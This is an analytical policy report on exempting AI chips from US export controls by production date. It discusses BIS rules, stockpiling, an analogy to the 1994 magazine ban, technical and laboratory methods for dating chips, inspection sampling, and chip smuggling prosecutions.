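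An exemption for chips made before a certain date would therefore need to address past violations. If BIS removed the licence requirement for every chip made before 2024, an H100 made in 2023 and smuggled into China that year would qualify, but General Prohibition Ten would still apply to anyone who dealt in it knowing its history. Unless BIS added an amnesty, buyers would have to know both when a chip was made and how it reached China.

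A release date can sometimes help with that second question. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The A100 had been on sale since 2020, so one in a Chinese data centre may have arrived lawfully before the restriction. The H100 had not yet reached the market, so an unlicensed H100 there is suspect whatever its production date. For the A100, the useful evidence is the import date, because a chip made in 2021 could have entered China in 2021 or 2023.

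### How BIS reread an older rule

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also reinterpreted a rule from October 2023, narrowing what companies had thought was exempt. That rule, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, requires a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted place. Many companies took this to cover only chips that a Chinese company would receive, so they believed a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips and rent out the computing power to Chinese companies. An industry grew up around that belief.

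According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the rule "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to such companies. BIS also considers a shipment to be "for" a Chinese company if that company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was to use more than half of the data centre's computing remotely. It advises companies to report themselves if they have violated the requirement.

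This test differs from the new 12 million TPP limit, and a data centre can fail either one and pass the other. The table assumes the chips were exported in 2024 and the exporter knew about the Chinese tenant but did not get a licence. The TPP figure for the H200, 15,832, comes from a National Law Review (2026) article on the rule.

| Data centre | Computing for the Chinese tenant | Over the 2026 limit? | Over half, under the 2023 rule? |
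|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s, 80 percent rented to the tenant | 12.7 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 H200s, 20 percent rented to the tenant | 31.7 million TPP | Yes | No |
| 500 H200s, all rented to the tenant | 7.9 million TPP | No | Yes |

The 90-day transition period fully helps only the data centre with 10,000 chips. The one with 1,000 chips can apply for a licence to continue, but on BIS's reading the original export was illegal, and a new licence wouldn't undo that. The one with 500 chips is under the new limit but still has a problem from 2024. If BIS is right, General Prohibition Ten could also make it risky for these two operators to keep using or resell the chips once they know of the violation.

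There are good reasons to doubt that BIS could enforce this reading against past exports. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale take this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centres contestable, and the National Law Review article describes the position as retroactive.

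BIS can answer that the old advice concerned the service of renting out computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns the hardware. The rental may not be an export, but shipping the chips to the data centre was, and the exporter may have known whom they were for. That is a reasonable reading of "for an entity", especially when a data centre was built for a single Chinese tenant, though it is weaker when the tenant came after the chips were delivered.

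Companies also had some warning in May 2025, when BIS said that "catch-all" controls might apply to chips sent to cloud providers that trained AI models for Chinese companies, according to Miller & Chevalier. But that statement was conditional and was based on other provisions, not on this reading. American courts can set aside a penalty if an agency did not give fair notice of how it read its rule, so companies that relied on the earlier advice have a serious defence, particularly for exports before May 2025.

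The reading still does not cover exports from before the 2023 rule, or exports to data centres where Chinese companies were neither the buyers nor the main users. To show that its chips are not covered, an operator needs the export date and the customer contracts from that time. The production date would prove little, because a chip made before the rule could have been exported after it.

### Stockpiling before a cutoff

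Buyers who expect a control often start stockpiling long before the government publishes it. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since early that year because they expected American restrictions. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. BIS did not issue the control until December.

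The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) that Samsung had helped Huawei build up 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban. It calculated that this was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages, each of which uses eight stacks. The total is an outside estimate and may be well off, but even half of it would supply 800,000 packages, so the control on new memory could not have stopped production for some time.

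Chinese companies also bought Nvidia chips ahead of controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered roughly 100,000 A800s, worth about $1 billion, for delivery that year, and a further $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia had modified to stay within the 2022 limits. BIS restricted it in October 2023. The new licence requirement was due to start after 30 days, but the government told Nvidia within a week that it applied immediately. The companies kept the chips that had already arrived, but their orders for 2024 were not exempt.

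The same thing happened with the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market. The Information reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. That month the government imposed a licence requirement. In its results for the quarter that ended in late April, Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales from before the requirement and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, so placing an order did not guarantee delivery.

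An exemption based on production date would change these incentives. Under the existing savings clauses, a Chinese buyer has to get the goods moving before the cutoff. If BIS had instead exempted all HBM made before December 31, 2024, Samsung could have stored its output in South Korea and shipped it to China in 2026. The stockpile would have depended only on how much Samsung could make by the cutoff, not on how much it could also sell and ship by then. A government can keep factories from adding to the exempt stock by choosing a cutoff date earlier than the rule's announcement, although someone can still misstate the age of newer goods.

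### The 1994 ban on large-capacity magazines

An American gun law shows how a production-date exemption can leave a large stock free to trade. From September 13, 1994, until September 2004, federal law banned the sale and possession of new ammunition magazines that held more than ten rounds, with exceptions such as police use. The law's definition of a banned magazine covered only those made after the ban's first day, so owners could keep and sell older ones.

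The law also required manufacturers to mark each new large-capacity magazine with a serial number that clearly showed it was made after the cutoff. Regulations required further marks, such as a notice that the magazine was restricted to police and government use. If a magazine had no such serial number, the law presumed that its owner could lawfully possess it.

That presumption was fair to owners, since manufacturers had not dated their older magazines and few people keep receipts for them. It also made a new magazine look exempt if someone filed off its number or made it without one.

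The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the US Department of Justice in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). He cited an industry estimate that Americans had at least 25 million large-capacity magazines available in 1995. A survey had found that 18 percent of civilian-owned guns were equipped with one in 1994.

The exempt stock then grew because the exemption also covered old magazines from abroad. Importers brought in nearly 4.8 million for commercial sale between 1994 and 2000, including almost 3.7 million in 1999 alone. Over the same period they received permission to import 47.2 million, nearly twice the estimated American stock. Koper noted that another 42 million or so might have arrived after 2000 or still be on the way.

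Koper compared police data from several cities and found that criminals' use of guns with large-capacity magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. Koper attributed this to the huge exempt stock and the imports, and expected any effect to appear only gradually. Figures in Koper's 2013 review fit that expectation. Such magazines were on 13 to 16 percent of the guns that Virginia police recovered between 1994 and 2000. The share fell to 9 percent by 2004, then rose to 20 percent by 2010, after the ban had ended. One state's police records can't establish the cause, but the timing suggests that the exempt stock took about a decade to thin out.

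The lesson about foreign stock also applies to chips. Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, and distributors and data centres hold them in many countries. An exemption for chips made before a cutoff covers those held abroad unless the government says otherwise, so counting only domestic chips would badly underestimate the exempt supply. The government could limit the exemption by capping the quantity or by covering only chips that owners register by a deadline.

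A rule that treats unmarked goods as old rewards people for removing marks, and the same would be true of chips. Chip regulators could more easily do the reverse and treat a chip without a readable date as new, because a few large companies make advanced chips and keep detailed production records.

The slow decline of the exempt stock applies less well to AI chips. A magazine from 1990 works about as well as one from 2000, but an AI chip loses much of its commercial value within several years as faster and more efficient ones appear. Exempt chips would therefore matter less over time even if none broke. But they could matter a great deal at first, since a large buyer can link thousands of older chips to train a model.

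Enforcement also differs. Millions of private owners could pass magazines to one another without crossing a border, and the police usually saw a magazine only after a crime. Chip exporters often need a licence and have to send the chips through customs, so officials have a chance to check the date before the chips leave. Koper's findings on crime are therefore weak evidence of how often chip exporters would get away with a false date.

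## How a chip's production date is established

A production-date rule works only if someone can find out when a factory made a particular chip. The companies that made it usually know, but an inspector without their records must rely on printed marks, electronic identifiers and physical clues, most of which only narrow the range of possible dates.

A fabricator might finish the wafer for an H200 chip in November 2024. A packager then seals the chip in January 2025, a board factory mounts it in March, and a server maker delivers it in April. With a cutoff of January 1, 2025, the chip is exempt only if the rule uses the wafer's completion date as the production date.

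Evidence can set either a latest or an earliest possible production date. An invoice from June 2024 that lists a chip's serial number shows that the chip existed by then. If a package contains a memory stack made in February 2025, the packager must have finished it after that. An owner who wants an exemption for an old chip needs evidence like the invoice, because evidence like the memory stack can only disprove the claim.

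The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Date it gives | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | Wafer and package | Fabricator, packager and designer | Private, and may stop at the batch |
| Identifier fused into the die | Wafer, by way of the batch | The chip itself | Only a number without the records |
| Device certificate | Factory programming, if dated | The chip and its maker | Recent GPUs only |
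| Serial number | Board or server assembly | Board maker and seller | Repairs and swapped labels |
| Sales record | Latest possible date | Seller and buyer | Often lists only a model and quantity |
| Date code | Package, usually to the week | Anyone who can see the package | Someone can alter it |
| Firmware version | Earliest date of the last update | Anyone running the machine | Owners install updates |

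### Manufacturers' records

Fabricators process wafers in lots, typically of 25. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies as large as the H200's, so one lot can yield up to 1,500 of them. The factory's software logs each lot at every step. Processing can take more than three months, so even a rule based on the wafer date has to specify whether that is the date processing started or finished.

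The packager then records which wafers it used in each assembly lot and when it sealed the packages. During testing, the designer can link each chip's identifier to its lot. Board and server makers usually add their own serial numbers to these records. With all of these records, an investigator can trace a GPU in a rack back to the week its wafer left the factory.

Companies keep these records for commercial reasons, such as letting the designer trace other chips from the same lot when some fail in the field. The records are therefore fairly trustworthy for chips made before anyone announced a cutoff, since nobody then had a reason to falsify the date. Later records deserve more suspicion, but a false date would still have to match the records of several companies.

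The chain of records can break where a factory splits or merges lots, or where a company tracks batches but not individual units. A modern package also contains parts of different ages. Nvidia's H200 has one GPU die and six stacks of high bandwidth memory, and its B200 has two GPU dies. If one B200 die came from a December wafer and the other from a January wafer, a rule based on the wafer date would need a further provision to determine the chip's date. A rule based on the package date is easier to administer because each chip has only one.

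Sales records are more widely available than production records, but they are weaker evidence. If a 2024 invoice for 1,000 H200s doesn't list serial numbers, a dealer could reuse it for a newer batch of the same size.

### Identifiers inside the chip

Many chips store an identifier in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer permanently burns during testing. The Linux operating system's code for Nvidia's Tegra processors, which are smaller chips for devices and vehicles, reads separate fused fields for the fabricator, the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Anyone with the fabricator's records could match the lot number to a date. Nvidia's manuals for its data-centre GPUs describe a unique identifier for each GPU but don't explain how to get a date from it.

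Fuses are hard to alter, but an inspector normally reads them through software, which is easier to tamper with. A modified driver could report the identifier of an older chip. The inspector therefore needs a response that the chip itself has signed.

High bandwidth memory has its own identifier, and this one includes a date. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, defines a register in its standard for this memory that holds the stack's serial number and its year and week of manufacture. An inspector would probably need the GPU maker's diagnostic tools to read the register, because it is accessed through a test port. The packager can't mount a stack before it is made, so the chip can't have been packaged before the date in the register. If a stack in the imagined H200 dates from mid-December 2024, a claim that the packager sealed the chip in October is false.

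### Device certificates and attestation

Recent data-centre GPUs support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a report on its own firmware and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine. Intel (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 and B200 among the GPUs its checking service supports, and the H200 shares the H100's architecture. Nvidia introduced the feature with the H100's generation, so an inspector cannot check the older A100 this way. Electronic proof is therefore weakest for the oldest chips, which would benefit most from an exemption.

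Nvidia's documents for its networking products describe how such a certificate is created. In switch systems, Nvidia gives each component that signs reports a private key that only that component can use, and a chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia's own certifying authority. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory installs one of the ConnectX-9 network card's certificates in write-protected memory during manufacturing. For switch trays, Nvidia uses a separate certifying authority at each factory, so a certificate can also identify where the tray was made. The details for GPUs may differ.

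The certificate for a chip's key includes the date on which its validity begins. If the factory enters the real date, the certificate gives an owner excellent evidence of the chip's age, because the chip must have existed when the factory certified its key. But manufacturers can enter a fixed placeholder instead, and a repair centre might issue a new certificate years later. An inspector has to learn the manufacturer's practice before relying on the date.

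Some dates in an attestation result are unrelated to the chip's age. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists an expiry date and revocation status for the certificates behind the firmware reference file, which contains the values the GPU's firmware should match. These show whether the reference file is still valid. Owners can also add certificates. The ConnectX-9, for example, has slots for customers' own certificate chains. A specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA, defines a certificate issuer broadly enough to include companies other than the manufacturer. If a cloud company installed a certificate in 2026, the certificate's date would show only when it was installed.

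### One full check

A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the attestation sequence for the H100 generation. An inspector could extend it into a check of the production date:

1. The inspector's software generates a random number and asks the GPU for a report that includes it.
2. The GPU returns measurements of its firmware, signed with its private key. The software also fetches the GPU's certificate.
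3. The software confirms that the certificate leads back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked it.
4. It verifies the signature and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
5. The inspector sends the certificate's serial number to Nvidia, which looks up the production record and replies with the wafer lot, the package date and the board's serial number.
6. The inspector compares the reply with the serial number on the label and, if it is visible, the date code on the package.

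For the imagined H200, Nvidia would reply that the wafer was finished in November 2024 and the package was sealed in January 2025. If the serial number on the board's label didn't match the one in the reply, someone might have swapped the label or a repair shop might have changed a part, so the inspector would ask for the repair history.

If the operator has set up a server for confidential computing, software can already carry out the first four steps on every GPU in it without anyone opening the server. The fifth step would need a new arrangement, because Nvidia does not appear to offer a public service for looking up production dates.

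The random number in step 1 stops an owner from replaying an old answer, but not from passing the request to another GPU. A dishonest data centre could keep some 2024 chips elsewhere and have them answer for newer ones. An inspector can prevent this by choosing the GPUs on the spot and testing them in a machine cut off from the owner's network. The software should also check that no certificate appears twice.

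### If the maker does not cooperate

An inspector can usually complete the first four steps without the maker's help, because Nvidia makes its certificates and reference values available to customers. These steps prove that the GPU is genuine and establish its identity, but they don't link that identity to a production date.

The fabricator or packager might supply the production date, although their records may cover only whole lots, not individual chips. Otherwise the inspector can compare the chip with others of known age. Suppose the designer numbers its lots in order, and invoices show that customers received chips from lot 5,140 in December 2024. A chip from lot 5,120 would then probably have been made before that month. This estimate depends on the assumption about numbering and would be a weak basis for a prosecution.

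A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over records. The United States could do this with Nvidia, but it has no such power over Huawei in China. For Huawei's chips, American officials would have to rely on printed marks, sales documents and laboratory work.

### Serial numbers, date codes and firmware

Nvidia's management software reports the serial number printed on a GPU board's label, so an inspector can compare the two without removing anything. The company's published driver code also defines a query for the board's build date and the date code of its memory, which are stored in a data area on the board. Nvidia may not fill in these fields on its current data-centre products. They were designed for inventory, and someone with the right tools could probably rewrite them.

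Repairs can leave a server's records out of step with the age of its chips without any intent to deceive. If a technician replaces a failed GPU module in a 2024 server with one made in 2026, the server's serial number and purchase papers still point to 2024. An inspector who reads only the chassis serial number would get the wrong date for that GPU.

A date code on the package is the most direct evidence of a chip's production date available without special access. It commonly has four digits for the year and week, so 2431 means week 31 of 2024, which began on July 29. The code usually shows when the chip was packaged, which is weeks or months after the wafer was made. Chip makers often print a lot code nearby, which they can trace to a wafer through their records. An inspector may have to remove a GPU's heat sink to see these marks.

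Even an accurate date code can leave it unclear whether a chip was made before the cutoff. Under the international week-numbering standard, the first week of 2025 ran from Monday, December 30, 2024 to Sunday, January 5. A chip with the code 2501 could therefore have been made before or after a cutoff of January 1. A rule can avoid this by setting its cutoff at the end of a numbered week.

Firmware is weak evidence of a chip's production date because owners update it. If a GPU runs a version released in March 2026, someone installed that version in March 2026 or later, but the chip could be years older. An old version is slight evidence that the chip is old. The evidence would be stronger if the maker confirmed that the factory had stopped using that version before the cutoff and that owners could not reinstall it.

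### What the US government has on file

American export filings have no field for a chip's manufacture date. eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, as of August 2026, lists 28 mandatory fields, including the export date, commodity code, quantity and value, as well as conditional and optional ones. The only field that identifies individual units is for used vehicles, so an exporter could enter 1,000 GPUs on one line with a single description.

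Export rules require serial numbers for some goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)* requires exporters to give the manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number of certain temporarily exported firearms. For certain products that contain advanced chips or match their performance, the same section requires only the label ".z" at the start of the description. The November 2026 rule did not change this, because it did not amend the part of the regulations that covers export filings.

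Serial numbers for chips would therefore fit into the existing system, and they would be more useful than a manufacture date field. An exporter could enter any date, but officials could later check a serial number against the maker's records and the chip itself. A false entry could already be a violation, because the filing counts as a statement to the government.

One field in American export filings could give officials indirect evidence of a chip's production date by showing that a shipment existed by a certain day. If foreign goods enter the United States through a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone, the later export filing must include a number that identifies the earlier entry or movement. The number is optional for other imported goods. Chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia do not need an American export filing, so this field cannot help date them.

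In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) required fabricators to send the government separate quarterly reports on controlled or presumptively controlled chips made for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer, the product names and the quantity sold that quarter, but no lot numbers, serial numbers or production dates. The requirement does not cover most AI chips, because the largest designers, including Nvidia and AMD, have full approval. For a lesser-known design, the first report that lists it would at least suggest when the fabricator began delivering it.

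### Laboratory examination

The electronics industry has standard methods for finding counterfeit parts, and some of them are useful for checking dates. The main standard for aerospace is SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016). It applies when a buyer has to use parts from a broker or parts with no documented history, and it sets the amount of testing according to the risk. SAE International says that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because that requires an unbroken chain of custody from the manufacturer. Similarly, a laboratory may disprove a claim that a chip is old, but if it finds nothing wrong, the chip could still be new.

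An examiner normally starts with the outside of the chip. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) includes tests for re-marking and resurfacing, and electron microscopy of surface texture. Counterfeiters often sand off the original marks, coat the surface and print new ones. Solvents can remove the coating, and the microscope can reveal the scratches underneath. The scratches are good evidence that someone has altered a date code, although the examination may not recover the original code. The procedure covers individual components and multi-chip modules, so a laboratory would need additional criteria for a complete GPU board.

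X-rays show the inside of a chip's package, usually without damaging it. As SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* explains, the laboratory compares the image with a known genuine example or, if it has none, with other parts in the sample. To tell a 2024 chip from a 2026 one, the laboratory would need genuine examples from both years, and the packager would need to have changed something visible in an X-ray between them, such as the arrangement of components around the die.

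Opening the package reveals more but destroys the chip. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis Test Methods* notes that this can expose changes the manufacturer made to the design, materials or process. Dies often have markings with a design name, a revision and sometimes a copyright year. These markings establish the earliest possible production date. A chip with a revision introduced in 2025 cannot have been made in 2024. However, a die marked 2022 could have been made in 2026, because the factory keeps using the same pattern.

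A laboratory can also cut through the die and measure the spacing of its transistors and wiring to identify the manufacturing process. The chip cannot be older than that process. The method is helpful for a chip of unknown origin, and analysts have used it on Huawei's processors. It adds very little for a known product such as the H200, because every H200 is made with the same Nvidia-specific TSMC process, whatever its year.

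### Why wear does not give a chip's age

Transistors slow down slightly with use, as voltage and heat gradually change their electrical properties, and researchers have built sensors that measure this. *Silicon Odometer* (Kim, Persaud and Kim, 2008) describes a test chip with two ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose signal circulates at a rate that depends on how fast the gates are. The researchers stressed one loop but not the other, and by comparing the two they could measure a frequency change of 0.02 percent.

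In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (2014), Zhang and Tehranipoor used the idea to detect used chips that a dealer might sell as new. In tests with 90-nanometre chips, they separated the effect of use from ordinary differences between chips. They also proposed a counter that records operating time in write-once memory, which could identify chips that had been used only very briefly.

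These measurements reflect a chip's use rather than its age. An H200 stored in a sealed box for two years will look almost new, while one run at full load for six months will look worn. Temperature and voltage also affect the rate of wear, and some of the wear reverses when the chip is off. Solder joints are a similarly poor guide to age, because the compounds that form in them over time grow faster in a hot machine.

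An operating-time counter could still help an owner prove that a chip is old. A chip that has run for 20,000 hours has existed for at least 833 days. If an inspector read that figure on December 5, 2026, the factory must have finished the chip by late August 2024. A low reading would not establish the chip's age. Transistor slowing is less reliable evidence, since an owner could speed it up by overheating the chip. Both methods require the designer to build in a sensor and let outsiders read it, so neither could be added to chips already in use.

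### How many chips to check

Some of these methods are too slow or destructive to use on every chip, so inspectors have to sample. If a share f of a large shipment is wrong and the inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of chips are misdated, the chance that all n chips in a random sample are correctly dated is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one misdated chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

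| Share of wrong chips | Sample for 95 percent confidence | Sample for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 90 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong chip, an inspector needs a sample of about three divided by the share of wrong chips. The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A small shipment needs fewer checks because the inspector does not test the same chip twice. If 4 chips in a shipment of 400 are wrong, a sample of 211 is enough, compared with 299 for a very large shipment with the same share of wrong chips.

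The formula assumes a perfect test. If a test recognises only half of the wrong chips, the inspector must halve f in the formula. Finding a problem that affects 5 percent of the chips then takes a sample of 119 instead of 59. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine chips would also produce about three false alarms in a sample of 299, so a single suspicious result should lead to a closer examination before anyone draws a conclusion.

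Electronic checks are more practical than destructive analysis for samples of this size. A data centre could run attestation on 299 GPUs, or on all of them, without damaging any. Opening 59 H200s in a laboratory would destroy almost $1.8 million worth of hardware, at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Opening only three would give the laboratory a 14 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 5 percent of the chips. Destructive analysis makes more sense for a few chips that other checks have already flagged.

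The sample also has to be random, which is difficult when GPUs come in servers of eight. Suppose a shipment has 200 servers and all the chips in 10 of them, or 5 percent, are wrong. An inspector who checks all 64 GPUs in eight randomly chosen servers has only a 34 percent chance of finding a wrong one. Checking one GPU in each of 64 randomly chosen servers raises the chance to about 98 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets no sample size or confidence level for the laboratory tests of H200s bound for China, so a laboratory could use either method.

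## Relabelled and repackaged hardware

Smugglers of AI chips have had little reason to lie about a chip's age, because American rules don't depend on it. Instead, they have hidden what the chips were and where they were going. Their methods would also matter under a cutoff date, because inspectors would use the labels and serial numbers that smugglers alter to look up when a chip was made. The best evidence of false dates comes from the trade in counterfeit electronic parts. Even honest sellers can have trouble with a cutoff date, because factories and repair shops build new products from old parts.

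### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper was a U.S. investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The authorities kept about $100 million of the chips from going overseas, a prosecutor said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

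The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, and there is no sign in the papers that Lenovo knew of the scheme. The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo the user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen, and a courier flew the boards there via Singapore and Hong Kong. For a second order, of 300 baseboards, Hsu named a Thai company as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

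The network then began sending chips through warehouses around New York, where workers changed the labels. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Fox (2025) described one of these warehouses under oath. On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels and product codes with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. By the next day the boxes had labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. A shipping company that handled the network's goods had been reporting exports of "adapters" to Canada since March. It left the classification field blank and declared that no licence was needed.

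BIS detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment from the warehouse, including 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 servers. Fox lists the part and model of another 23 Nvidia baseboards as unknown because their labels had been changed. The buyers could still identify the boards, because the people they sent to check the goods carried photographs of Nvidia's labels and of the boards with SANDKYAN stickers.

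Only Hsu and Hao Global had pleaded guilty by early 2026, and the court had set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling. They accuse Benlin Yuan of organizing the buyers' inspection and helping to invent an explanation for BIS. Gong and Yuan both pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston, The Wire China reported.

### What the false labels and papers hid

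The SANDKYAN labels hid the maker and model of the chips, and the shipping papers hid the type of goods and their destination. Nobody in the case is accused of making a chip look older. The network removed or covered Nvidia's labels on both A100s and much newer H200s.

Covering a label can hide a chip's age as a side effect. An inspector needs to know the model to apply a release-date rule, and needs a serial number or date code to apply a production-date rule. The labels on the 23 unidentified baseboards had none of these. The inspector could still try to read the identifiers stored in the chips, but that takes more time and equipment than reading a label.

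Hiding a chip's date is easier than faking it, but if a rule treats undated chips as new, a seller gains nothing by covering the label. To claim an exemption, the seller needs a serial number that Nvidia's records link to an older chip, and an invented SANDKYAN number would not match any record. The Gatekeeper labels are therefore good evidence that smugglers can get past a quick look, but weak evidence that they could pass a check against the manufacturer's records.

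The statement against Yuan also describes an attempt to falsify the paperwork. After BIS detained the goods, members of the network allegedly discussed which company should pose as the buyer and noted that they would have to "fill in" contracts, purchase orders and invoices. Yuan allegedly objected to naming Yuan's company because the "time is wrong" on some of the documents and the manipulation would be obvious.

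That is the closest the case comes to a false date. The supplier, the warehouse and the carriers already had dated records of the goods, so any new account had to match all of those records. A dealer who falsely claimed to have bought a chip in 2024, when it was made in 2026, would have the same problem, but only if the inspector asked other companies for their records, because the dealer's own invoice could look genuine.

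### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in New York alleged a much larger scheme in March 2026, when they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

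The Southeast Asian company was supposed to be the user, so the defendants had to make it look as if the servers were still there. For an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, they allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers that looked like Supermicro's products. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

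The US Department of Commerce planned its own check that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun's sentencing is expected on September 8, 2027, and Chang is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. Sun's plea does not establish that Chang or Liaw is guilty. Supermicro itself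 is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

This scheme hid the servers' location. The labels didn't need to misstate what the servers were or when Supermicro had built them. If an inspector had copied a real server's serial number from a dummy and asked Supermicro for the production date, the company would have given the correct date for a server that was already in China.

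Someone could also get around a cutoff date by putting the label from an old server, with its genuine serial number, on a new one. The manufacturer's records would then support the false date. Car thieves similarly sell stolen cars under the identification numbers of scrapped ones. If exempt H200s sold for $5,000 more than other H200s, the label from a broken exempt chip could be worth almost that much to a dishonest dealer. A government could reduce the supply of these labels by requiring owners to report exempt chips they scrap.

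A relabelled new server would also be harder to spot than a dummy. An inspector can expose a dummy by switching it on, but a 2026 server with a 2024 label would work normally. The inspector would have to compare the label with the identity that the chip reports and signs.

Smuggling cases keep appearing, but the public charges still concern the hardware's destination. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the Justice Department announced on October 1, 2026 that agents had arrested the owner of a California technology company, who was indicted on charges of smuggling servers containing American GPUs to China.

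### Parts with impossible date codes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has tested directly whether sellers will put false dates on electronic parts. In 2011 and 2012 it set up a fictitious company, joined two online trading platforms and asked for military-grade parts. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that 396 vendors responded, 334 of them in China. GAO generally chose among the lowest offers and bought 16 parts, all from vendors in China:

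- Seven were obsolete or rare parts with real part numbers.
- Five had real part numbers but date codes later than the manufacturer's last production.
- Four had part numbers that no manufacturer had ever used.

None of the 16 parts was legitimate. An independent laboratory judged all 12 parts with real part numbers to be "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. The five parts with impossible date codes came from four vendors. Two of the five were the same model of memory chip, which its maker had last shipped in 2003. GAO bought them from different vendors, and they arrived marked 2006 and 2007. A voltage regulator that its maker had begun to discontinue in 2001 arrived marked 2008.

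Some vendors supplied chips with false dates even when GAO had not asked for an impossible date. Two of the orders for the seven obsolete or rare parts included chips with dates that the manufacturer said could not be right.

The laboratory ran up to nine tests on each of the five parts GAO had ordered with impossible dates. The table shows the results of seven of these tests.

| Test | Parts tested | Parts that failed |
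|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 5 | 5 |
| Electron microscopy of the surface | 5 | 5 |
| Solvents and scraping on the markings | 3 | 3 |
| Opening the package to examine the die | 5 | 3 |
| Analysis of the metals | 5 | 2 |
| X-ray of the inside | 5 | 1 |
| Package dimensions | 5 | 0 |

Examining the surface worked best because the vendors had changed the markings there. Both memory chips passed inspection when the laboratory opened them, and GAO describes the dies in one order as consistent with the authentic part. The chips may have been genuine old ones with false dates. A production-date rule would face much the same problem, since an H200 with a false date would be a genuine H200 inside.

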